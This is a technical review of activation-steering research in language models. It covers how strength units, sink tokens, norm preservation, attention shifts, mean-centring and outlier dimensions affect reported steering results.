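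Measurements in current models suggest that the example is realistic. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms three quarters of the way through seven models on ten text datasets. They report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the 20-token example, it is about 360%.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
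|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

Aparin and Gaintseva trace much of the variation in norm across prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models to the first position, which acts as an attention sink. At the last prompt token, a single number describes the norm well in every model except Gemma. A coefficient meant for generated text should be based on the norms of generated tokens, and one meant for the whole prompt should be based on a median or on each token's own norm. However, scaling to each token's own norm adds an enormous vector at the sink token, even when the relative strength is small.

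### Does steering get easier in larger models?

The choice of unit matters most when researchers compare models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited such comparisons in 17 open-weight models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its most detailed test covered five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each concept, such as Paris, from a few sentences about it and ten neutral ones. They added the vector while the model read neutral prompts and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards the concept.

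Wu and colleagues started with common defaults: the difference vector at its original length, one coefficient for all models, a fixed layer, and the probability of the target word's first token as the outcome. With these choices, steerability rose steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, as if it were an ability that emerges with scale, which no steering paper had claimed. They cite an earlier study of Llama 2 models in which steering became less effective with size, and argue that uncalibrated units can produce either pattern.

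The fixed coefficient produced an intervention of different strength in each model. The length of the difference vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm across the Qwen3 sizes, with no clear relation to size. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the residual rotates by 7° in one model and 15° in another. This variation makes the models incomparable, but it would not by itself produce a steady rise, so other choices must have contributed.

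Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm. They also changed the outcome measure to the log-probability of words for the target concept minus that of words for a matched control, such as Tokyo when the target was Paris. A concept passed if its own vector raised this difference, the control's vector lowered it, and random directions did not raise it.

On this measure, the effect of steering grew with strength at first, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then declined as stronger steering degraded the model's predictions. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so a single strength can be below the peak in one model and above it in another, even when researchers express it as a fraction of the norm.

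The result also depended on the layer. At two thirds of the model's depth and a relative strength of 1, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that steerability drops sharply in larger models, the opposite of the first result.

Wu and colleagues used cross-validation to avoid choosing the layer and steering strength arbitrarily. They tried three layers and five strengths on 24 concepts, which they divided into four groups. For each group, they picked the combination with the largest average effect on the other three groups, then scored it on the group left out.

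With this procedure, the pass rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the average effect was clearly positive at every size. For all five models, the procedure selected a layer at about 80% of the model's depth, which was the deepest of the three options, so the best layer may be deeper. Late layers also suit the outcome measure, because a direction made from sentences about Paris can raise the scores of Paris-related words with few layers left before the output.

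The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so the trend is not statistically significant, but a moderate trend is still possible. The Qwen3 models span about 4.5 doublings, so a slope of 0.73 would add 3.3 to an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

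They then tested which choice had created the original trend. They kept the new outcome measure and the 24 concepts, and tried both units (raw and normalized) with both ways of choosing the operating point (fixed and held-out). None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rise came from the combination of raw units, the original outcome measure and the fixed operating point, and that correcting any one of them removes it.

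The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. All four combinations used the new outcome measure, so the analysis does not show what happens when a researcher corrects only the units or only the operating point. The interval for raw units at a fixed point also barely includes zero. For normalized units with held-out selection, the slope was again +0.31, but its interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05, about eight times as wide as in the main analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, so the main analysis's interval may be too narrow. The audit shows that the apparent rise depends on measurement choices, but it gives weaker evidence of how much each choice contributes.

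Steering also worked in five larger models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Average effects ranged from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, all significantly above zero. These models come from several families and were tested at a coarser set of layers and strengths, so their results do not extend the Qwen3 trend line.

A positive effect on this measure does not guarantee usable text. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the Paris vector at a relative strength of 0.2 turned a neutral story into a fluent one that included the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the model only repeated words such as "Parisian" and "France". Yet the held-out search used strengths from 0.25 to 4. The audit compares word scores, so the strength with the best scores may be too high for the model to write fluently. Researchers who care about generated text should therefore also require fluency when choosing the operating point.

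The audit's other tests suggest that such problems arise mainly where researchers select components or intervene. Wu and colleagues could read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of all 17 models, and this test didn't require them to choose a steering strength. Results for language-specific neurons were less stable. When they ranked neurons by their effect on the model's loss and removed the top ones, they found significant selectivity for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. Ranking by activation instead, they found significant selectivity for each language in seven of nine models.

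### Residual norms and class differences

The difference between two classes of input is another natural unit of strength, besides a fraction of the residual norm. Zhou (2026) uses this unit in *FearCaut-Qwen*, which steers the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make it more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for frightening and neutral scenes, so a coefficient of 1 shifts an activation by that difference.

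In the three layers that Zhou considered, residual norms were about 244 to 391 and class differences were 33 to 59 long, so the residual norm was about seven times as large as the class difference. Zhou measured steering strength in units of the class difference because adding a vector as long as the residual norm would push the model far beyond any contrast in the data.

The model had to choose which of four emotions a scene showed, and adding even one class difference (a coefficient of 1) steered it too strongly. With the fear vector at a coefficient of 0.5, it answered "fear" for 13% of the validation images, up from 5% without steering, and its accuracy remained acceptable. Its accuracy averaged over the four classes fell from 61% to 34% at a coefficient of 1 and 37% at a coefficient of 2, where guessing would give 25%. The sadness vector had no usable strength, since every positive coefficient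 made the model answer "sadness" almost every time. At a coefficient of 0.5, the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%.

Half a class difference is only about 7% of the residual norm, which rotates the residual by 4° if the steering vector is perpendicular to it. That seems low compared with the relative strength of 0.2 at which Llama-3.1-8B stayed fluent. However, Zhou defines fear vectors at three neighbouring layers, and these add up in the residual stream if all three are applied and point in similar directions. The total rotation would then be about 12° at a coefficient of 0.5 and 23° at a coefficient of 1. A paper that steers several layers should therefore report the combined change as well as the strength at each layer.

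Zhou prefers essentially the same unit that Wu and colleagues criticize, because their raw vector was also a difference between class averages, but the two studies have different purposes. The unit relates an intervention to natural variation within one model, but the same multiple can mean quite different rotations in different models, as the range from 0.12 to 0.27 in Qwen3 shows. The unit also depends on the texts or images in the two classes, since a starker contrast gives a longer vector.

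Converting between multiples of the class difference and fractions of the residual norm requires only the two lengths. If the class difference has length 42 and the residual norm is 300, a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector of length 21, or 7% of the norm. Equal values in either unit may still affect two models differently, because later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others.

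### Does the rotation or the length do the work?

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length, and a single coefficient controls both changes. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects by comparing six steering operations. They measured alignment as the cosine between the activation and the steering direction, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

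| Operation | What stays the same across tokens | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | The added vector | Changes |
| Addition, then rescaling | The added vector | Original |
| Matched addition | The final cosine | Changes |
| Spherical steering | The final cosine | Original |
| Fixed-angle rotation | The angle of rotation | Original |
| Spherical steering with scaling | The final cosine | Original times a factor $\beta$ |

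Matched addition computes a separate coefficient for each token. If the token's activation has norm $r$ and cosine $q$ with the steering direction, the coefficient that produces a final cosine $\gamma$ is

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-q^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - q\right)$$

To reach a target cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction, an activation perpendicular to that direction needs an added vector 0.58 times its own norm, while one that already has a cosine of 0.3 needs only 0.25 times its norm. Ordinary addition adds the same vector to both, so it undershoots the target at one token and overshoots it at another.

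The experiments covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Aparin and Gaintseva first checked which part of the activations carries information about these concepts by training linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the norm alone. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 81.6%, 81.1% and 53.8%, where guessing gives about 50%. The other models and concepts gave similar results. Even in Gemma, where norms vary widely, the norm carried almost no information about the concept.

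Direction thus carries the information about these concepts, but length might still affect how well the model performs when steered. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva held the final cosine fixed and multiplied the length by a factor $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows the average improvement on the steering tasks at the original length, and the factor by which perplexity on ordinary text rose with and without extra length.

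| Final cosine | Rotation from perpendicular | Task improvement, $\beta=1$ | Perplexity, $\beta=1$ | Perplexity, $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.6 points | 1.10 times | 1.12 times |
| 0.3 | 17° | 6.0 points | 1.71 times | 1.69 times |
| 0.5 | 30° | 6.7 points | 7.98 times | 6.21 times |
| 0.7 | 44° | 3.5 points | 152 times | 83.5 times |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability, but in the range where steering is practical, rotation accounts for nearly all of both the benefit and the damage. Changing $\beta$ across its whole range moved task scores by at most 2.5 points. At a cosine of 0.3, which already gives most of the improvement, 20% more length makes almost no difference. At the highest setting, the extra length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but only from 152 times its original value to 83 times, which hardly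 makes the model more useful.

The damage appears at similar angles in the audit's example, where the Paris vector left the text fluent at about 11° and ruined it at about 19°, assuming perpendicular vectors. Here, perplexity is still moderate at 17° and very high at 30°. These angles come from different models, layers and measures, so they are only a rough guide to where damage may start, and each model still needs to be tested. Some of the rise in perplexity may also come from rotating the sink token, since the intervention applies to every position.

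Two interventions with the same strength and the same alignment with the concept can still do different amounts of harm, depending on how they change the rest of the activation. In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the final cosine fixed but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11°. Perplexity rose by about another 22%. It rose more when they turned the activation towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot than towards random directions, although they tried only a few of each.

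Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length matters, even though RMSNorm removes it, because a longer vector has more capacity to hold the concept along with everything else the model needs. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream is a running sum. Spherical steering shrinks the original content to make room for the concept. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the concept direction and is steered to a cosine of 0.7, its original content shrinks to 71% of its size. Later blocks then add outputs that are larger than usual relative to that content. Extra length partly offsets this by scaling the original content back up. Matched addition avoids the shrinkage because it leaves the perpendicular part of the activation unchanged.

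### Do activations lie near a sphere?

Methods that preserve the norm often start from the claim that activations at a given layer have about the same norm, so they lie near the surface of a sphere and steering should move them along it. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, support the claim with measurements from eight models on 5,918 question-answer pairs. From the fourth layer on, the coefficient of variation of the last token's norm was at most 8.5% in the four models they steered and at most 14.6% across all eight.

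Aparin and Gaintseva found similar coefficients of variation at the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, mostly between 4% and 15%, but much larger ones in Gemma-2-9B-it, from 17% to 88% depending on the texts. They suspect the cause is the extra normalization that Gemma applies to each block's output. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Dalili and colleagues measured only 5% to 13% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The choice of texts doesn't account for the gap either, because both studies included questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the coefficient for Gemma-2-9B-it was 51% on them. The studies also used different model sizes, and Dalili and colleagues took the last token after an answer rather than at the end of a prompt.

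The sphere is therefore a fair approximation for activations at one token position and one layer in many models. It fails across a whole prompt, because the sink token's activation can have a hundred times the norm of its neighbours'. Norm-preserving steering is still possible, since it can preserve each token's norm without assuming that all tokens have the same norm.

Even where activations lie close to a sphere, adding a small vector barely moves them off it. If the standard deviation of their norms is about 10% of the mean, adding a perpendicular vector with a relative strength of 0.25 lengthens an activation by 3%, well within the normal range. At a strength of 1, the increase is 41%, or about four standard deviations. The argument that addition pushes activations off the sphere therefore applies mainly at strengths where the rotation alone would already do serious damage.

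### Should steering preserve the norm?

COBRAS, a norm-preserving method proposed by Dalili and colleagues, moves each activation along the sphere towards examples of a desired behaviour and away from examples of an undesired one. It beat seven other steering methods on the main measures of helpfulness and truthfulness in all four models tested, and on toxicity in three of them. It also has a gate that can weaken the steering on prompts that differ from its examples.

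It is less clear how much of this success comes from the spherical geometry. When Dalili and colleagues replaced the spherical calculations with straight-line ones in LLaMA3.1-8B, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell only from 63.6% to 61.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much more, from 49.5% to 15.1%. However, the replacement also changed the gate, which controls how much steering each prompt receives, so the mathematics problems received far more steering. With the spherical geometry but no gate, GSM8K accuracy was 0.6%. The gate therefore did far more than the geometry to preserve the model's other abilities.

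Comparisons with ordinary addition are also mixed. The table shows results in LLaMA3.1-8B for vectors meant to increase truthfulness, without any gate. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Steering method | Truthful and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Spherical steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |

Spherical steering was slightly better on the target task and much worse on the others. In the toxicity test, it raised perplexity more than addition did in Qwen2.5-7B (68 against 28) but less in Falcon-7B (22 against 76). Aparin and Gaintseva found that rescaling after ordinary addition changed little, but that at high strength, fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition did. Both methods preserve the norm, and the comparison matched their average cosine. They spread the rotation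 differently across tokens, so the average cosine alone does not describe the strength of either.

Xenos and colleagues report an even less favourable result for Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. They scored how well each method made Qwen3-8B express basic emotions, counting only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant. Angular Steering scored 22 out of 100, close to the unsteered model's 20, while adding a difference-of-means vector scored 62. The gaps were similar in Llama and Gemma. The fixed plane may explain the low scores as much as the constant norm does, because it restricts the directions in which the method can move an activation.

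Most of these comparisons choose a strength separately for each method and do not match the rotation that each token receives. When a method looks safer, the reason could be that it preserves the norm or that it rotated the activations less. The comparison between matched addition and spherical steering is cleaner because both produce the same direction at every token. The two performed similarly at small angles. At large angles, where supporters of strict norm preservation expect it to help most, addition usually did less damage.

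## How do sink tokens and outlier dimensions distort steering?

A steering vector with a sensible size at ordinary tokens can still give misleading results. It may have a quite different effect at a sink token, it may shift attention for reasons unrelated to the concept, and much of it may consist of features that all text shares.

### Steering at a sink token

In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the sink token had a norm of 3,000 and ordinary tokens had a norm of 30. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 15 to every token turns the ordinary tokens by 27° and the sink token by only 0.3°. Scaling the vector to half of each token's norm turns every token by 27°, but adds a vector of length 1,500 to the sink token. If that vector is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates, it changes each one by about 23, while most of the sink token's coordinates are normally around 0.2.

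The choice also affects how much of the steering vector an attention head passes on. If $\hat v$ is perpendicular to every activation and token $i$ turns by $\theta_i$, RMSNorm gives the head that token's usual content multiplied by $\cos\theta_i$, plus $\sqrt{d}\,\sin\theta_i\,\hat v$. With attention weights $p_i$ and value matrix $W_V$, the steering term in the head's output is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\Big(\sum_i p_i \sin\theta_i\Big)\, W_V \hat v$$

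Suppose the head gives 80% of its attention to the sink and the weights stay the same. The sum is then about 0.09 for the fixed vector and 0.45 for the scaled one. The head therefore passes on five times as much of the scaled vector, even though the two interventions look identical at ordinary tokens.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives a related formula for replacing many edits with one. Adding $\beta r$ at a single position $j$ has nearly the same effect on a head's output as adding $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$ that includes $j$, if

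$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i}{p_j}$$

The match is only approximate because the edits also change the attention weights. A token with 80% of the attention needs a coefficient of only $1.25\lambda$ to replace steering at every position, while a token with 2% needs $50\lambda$. The sink is a less efficient place to steer than these coefficients suggest, because the formula multiplies $r$ directly by the value matrix without normalizing first. A vector added to the residual stream before RMSNorm would have to be about 100 times longer at the sink than at an ordinary token to have the same effect. Heads also differ in how much they attend to the sink, so no single $\beta$ works for all of them.

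The simplest solution is not to steer sink tokens. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, adds a vector with the same norm as the token's own activation, which rotates the activation by 45° if the two are perpendicular. But it edits only paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, so it never edits the first position. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it also starts no earlier than the 256th generated token.

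Skipping the first position does not always protect every sink. *House of Cards* (2024) found that, in LLaMA2-7B, putting a BOS token before a text starting with "Summer" moved the massive activations from "Summer" to the BOS token, but the first full stop kept its own. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the text began with a BOS token, so without one there may be none to avoid. Researchers can find the affected tokens by checking activation norms instead of assuming their positions.

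Steering at an early layer can weaken a massive activation that the same vector would hardly affect ten layers later. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP block in layer 7 creates the massive activations, so the first token does not have them yet at layer 3. The block's output grows with the squared cosine between its input and a trigger direction. If a perpendicular steering vector of relative strength $\rho$ reaches the block unchanged, it multiplies the output by $1/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 0.8 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.5 at a strength of 1.

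*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared how strongly a model can be steered at different positions before its text becomes corrupted. The table gives the largest steering factors.

| Steered positions | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

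Steering the whole prompt was 10 to 16 times more delicate than steering only its last token. The sink is probably not the main cause if the layer comes after the massive activations form, because a fixed vector barely changes the direction of the sink token's activation. Damage to the many ordinary prompt tokens is more likely the cause, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of steering the first token. A direct test would steer the prompt twice with the same vector, once including the sink and once skipping it. The results should nearly match for a fixed vector, but may differ greatly for a vector scaled to each token's norm.

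### What happens when an edit changes the sink?

Rotating a token's hidden state far enough can create or destroy a sink. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a speech recognition system built on Llama, in which some tokens in the middle of the input had become sinks. Their hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's. Rotating two of them towards neighbouring ordinary tokens removed the attention sinks and massive activations, while rotating an ordinary token towards the BOS direction created both. A steering vector with a large component along the BOS direction could therefore turn ordinary tokens into sinks.

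Partial changes to the massive activation also affect sinks. As Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues gradually lowered its norm, sinks generally weakened, but not smoothly or fully predictably. They also found massive activations at the BOS token of OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, so this concern applies to a model with a learned sink parameter in its softmax.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, November 2026) edited the first position without adding a steering vector, by letting the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at one layer. The BOS activation is normally almost the same for every input. With this change, it held enough information to pick out the right input from 500 candidates up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

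Later layers then paid less attention to the BOS token in all five settings that Zhu and colleagues examined, with drops ranging from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma models, most of the freed attention went to image tokens, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it went to the question and instructions. Editing one position can thus redirect half of the attention in later layers, and a researcher who saw only the output might attribute its change to a concept.

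The edit also raised average accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting, from 56.2% to 60.9% on four text benchmarks in Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.3% to 78.6% on four image benchmarks in Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Zhu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose the best layer for each model and benchmark, while the prompting baseline had no layer to choose. Llama had the larger gain but the smaller shift in attention, so weakening the sink cannot fully explain the improvement.

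Still, a weaker sink is not necessarily harmful. Setting massive activations to zero breaks a model, but this edit replaces the sink's content with information the model itself computed from the prompt. *SinkTrack* (2026) instead uses content from outside, injecting features of the context into the BOS activation. When Zhu and colleagues ran it every five layers, average accuracy rose in three of six settings and fell in the other three.

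*SinkTrack* reports that the ranking of layers by their attention to the BOS token after the injection was highly correlated with the ranking before it, and concludes that the method preserves the model's attention hierarchy. But a rank correlation doesn't measure changes that keep the order the same. If every layer's attention to the BOS token halved, the correlation would still be perfect. To tell whether an edit has disturbed the sink, researchers need to compare the attention weights themselves.

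### Rounding in massive dimensions

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the values it can represent are 16 apart, so it stores an activation of 2,500 as 2,496. If a steering vector adds 5 to that activation, the sum of 2,501 rounds back to 2,496 and the addition has no effect. If it adds 9, the sum of 2,505 rounds up to 2,512, so the activation increases by 16 instead of 9.

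This rounding hardly matters for a single edit, because a component of 5 would turn an activation of norm 3,000 by only 0.1°. Rounding affects measurements more. Two sink activations of 2,503 and 2,505 differ by 2, but bfloat16 stores them as 2,496 and 2,512, so a steering vector computed from that pair alone would have a spurious entry of 16, far larger than most of its real entries. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error, but only if the average uses a more precise format. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Researchers can convert activations to 32-bit numbers before averaging to avoid accumulation errors and further rounding, but this cannot recover digits already lost in the model.

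### How steering moves attention

The effect on attention is easiest to see when a researcher adds a vector directly to a head's queries. Let $q$ be a query, $k_j$ the key of token $j$ and $d_h$ the head's dimension. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score of token $j$ by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. The softmax ignores any change that is the same for all tokens, so only differences between keys matter:

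$$\frac{p'_j}{p'_m} = \frac{p_j}{p_m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot(k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a number used in a calculation. If steering lowers that token's score by 1 relative to all the others, its weight falls to 20%. Doubling the steering strength lowers the score by 2 instead, and the weight falls to 8%. Unlike other keys, the sink's key hardly changes from text to text, so a given steering vector raises or lowers the sink's score relative to other keys in much the same way on every prompt.

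Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream can shift attention in another way. The vector reaches the keys of all ordinary tokens, but normalization nearly removes it from the sink's key. Leaving aside positional codes and the shrinkage of the original content, every ordinary token's score changes by the same amount $c$, while the sink's does not. If ordinary tokens had a share $w$ of the attention, their new share is

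$$w' = \frac{w e^{c}}{w e^{c} + 1 - w}$$

With $w = 20\%$, a shift of $+1$ doubles the ordinary tokens' share of attention to 40% and makes the head more active, while a shift of $-1$ cuts the share to 8% and makes the head less active. In both cases, the ordinary tokens' attention weights stay in the same proportion to each other. Without a sink, the common shift would cancel.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how steering the queries redirects attention. It defined each head's focus set as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the head's attention on ordinary tasks. In texts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually contained fewer than 30 tokens. Steering often shifted attention from the focus set to the remaining tokens, and the shift grew steadily with steering strength. In one mathematics problem, the steered model wrote that the prompt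 did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

As a remedy, they collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and other tokens, find the few directions that account for most of these differences, and remove those directions from the steering vector. They do this only in the 20% of heads most prone to losing focus. The table shows results for LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA measures the target behaviour. GSM8K (mathematics) and ARC (science questions) measure side effects, averaged over four steering tasks.

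| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Adding to the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Adding to the queries | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| Adding to the queries, with projection | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The projection recovers most of the ability lost to steering while hardly changing the target score. When the model had to find a fact hidden in a 16,000-token text, its accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with the projection. The damage without the projection is probably larger than in typical use, because Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength with the best target score, regardless of side effects.

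The focus set also includes the sink, because it is defined by attention alone and not by a token's importance. In the many heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention, the sink alone can fill the focus set. A loss of focus in one of these heads means that a nearly idle head has started attending to other tokens, not that the model has stopped attending to the price of the pizza. Both changes could do harm, but telling them apart would require measuring attention to the sink separately.

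*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, April 2026), a circuit study, seems to show the opposite. It steered the residual stream of three models with a vector for a single concept, then repeated the runs with all attention weights frozen at their unsteered values. The steering effect fell by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%. In these models, the vector seems to work mainly by changing what heads copy from each token, and much less by changing which tokens they attend to.

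The two findings are compatible. Query steering acts only through attention weights, so freezing them would remove its effect entirely, whereas a vector added to the residual stream also reaches the values and the MLP blocks. The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the target behaviour survived with frozen attention, while Luo and colleagues tested how steering affected unrelated abilities. Attention shifts could contribute little to the target behaviour and still cause much of the damage to other abilities. Researchers could test this by steering the residual stream with frozen attention and measuring the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. If accuracy recovered while the target behaviour remained, the attention shifts would be a side effect.

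### When the vector contains a shared mean

Activations at a given layer are usually not centred on zero. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation from a set of texts as

$$x_i = a_i f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f$ is the feature the texts share, $a_i$ is its strength, $b$ is an offset present in all text, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. Averaging over many activations removes $\varepsilon_i$ but keeps $b$. A steering vector made from that average alone therefore contains the offset as well as the feature.

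A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the average activation is (40, 5, 0) for fantasy stories and (40, 0, 5) for sports stories, and the average for all text is (40, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of the two story vectors is

$$\frac{40^2}{40^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.98$$

so they look almost identical, although their genre-specific parts are perpendicular. The genre accounts for only 1.5% of each vector's squared length. Steering with the fantasy vector would mostly push the model towards the average of all text. Mean-centring, which subtracts the average for all text, leaves (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), with a similarity of zero. The reference texts need to be broad, however. Subtracting the average of just the two genres would give (0, 2.5, −2.5) and (0, −2.5, 2.5), which would make the genres look like exact opposites.

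Jorgensen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 XL. They computed average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 and looked up which words ranked highest for each vector. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

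Centring also improved steering in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, when average activations were used to trigger tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and centring did not help at some layers. A larger offset at a layer did not predict a larger benefit there. The offset was much smaller in the Llama 2 models than in GPT-J, so the size of the gain may differ in other models.

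Sink tokens can distort centring. Jorgensen and colleagues average activations over all token positions, so the first token contributes more to the average when texts are shorter. Suppose the first token has an activation of 3,000 in one dimension. It adds 30 to the average over 100-token stories but only 10 to the average over 300-token reference texts. Subtracting the reference average then leaves 20 in that dimension just because the stories are shorter. Excluding sink tokens from both averages, or using only the last token of each text, avoids this.

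A difference-of-means vector cancels the offset, which Jorgensen and colleagues suggest may be one reason such vectors work. But it doesn't cancel random variation, and outlier dimensions tend to vary more than others. For example, with 50 prompts per class, the typical error in the difference is 4 in an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 20, and 0.1 in an ordinary dimension with a standard deviation of 0.5. If there are 4,095 ordinary dimensions, the single outlier dimension contributes 28% of the error's squared length.

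Reusing the same neutral prompts for several concepts creates another false similarity. If $v_1 = m_1 - m_0$ and $v_2 = m_2 - m_0$, both vectors contain the sampling error of the neutral mean $m_0$. With equal numbers of prompts and no real concept in either vector, their expected cosine similarity is about 0.5, which a researcher might mistake for a relation between the concepts. Using separate neutral prompts for each vector removes the shared error.

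### Are outlier dimensions noise or signal?

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), among others, argued in their work on "rogue dimensions" that a few extreme coordinates can hide meaningful distinctions between texts. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) cite this work in *Embracing Anisotropy* but argue that dimensions become large because they specialize in particular subjects, and that steering only those dimensions works better than steering all of them.

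To test this, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they took 50 questions, ranked the dimensions by average magnitude, and built a steering vector by subtracting the activations on questions the model got wrong from those on questions it got right. They then kept only the vector's top 100 to 500 dimensions and tested it on 50 other questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

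| Model | Accuracy without steering | All dimensions | Selected dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 38.8% | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.6% | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | +1.5 | +2.4 |

The advantage appears in all five models, but the comparison is biased towards the selected dimensions. Roh and colleagues report the best result for each subject over all settings they tried, scored on the test questions themselves. They tried 50 settings for the selected dimensions (ten strengths for each of five numbers of dimensions) but only ten for the full vector. With 50 test questions, one answer changes accuracy by 2 points. If each setting changed accuracy at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent settings would show an average gain of 3.1 points and the best of 50 a gain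 of 4.5. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the gap.

The comparison also has no control that steers the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, so it can't rule out that keeping fewer dimensions helps only because it makes the intervention smaller. Most of the selected dimensions are not outliers. In Gemma-2-2B on biology questions, the largest dimension has an average magnitude of 115, the hundredth largest has 1.9, and the average dimension has 1.2.

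There is better evidence that some large dimensions carry meaning. When Roh and colleagues zeroed the fifth-ranked dimension for a subject, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 points when they zeroed the fifth-ranked dimension for another subject chosen at random. In Gemma-2-2B, dimension 2106 responds to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". In biology questions, 73% of the tokens that activate it most are biological terms, while in mathematics questions most are general words.

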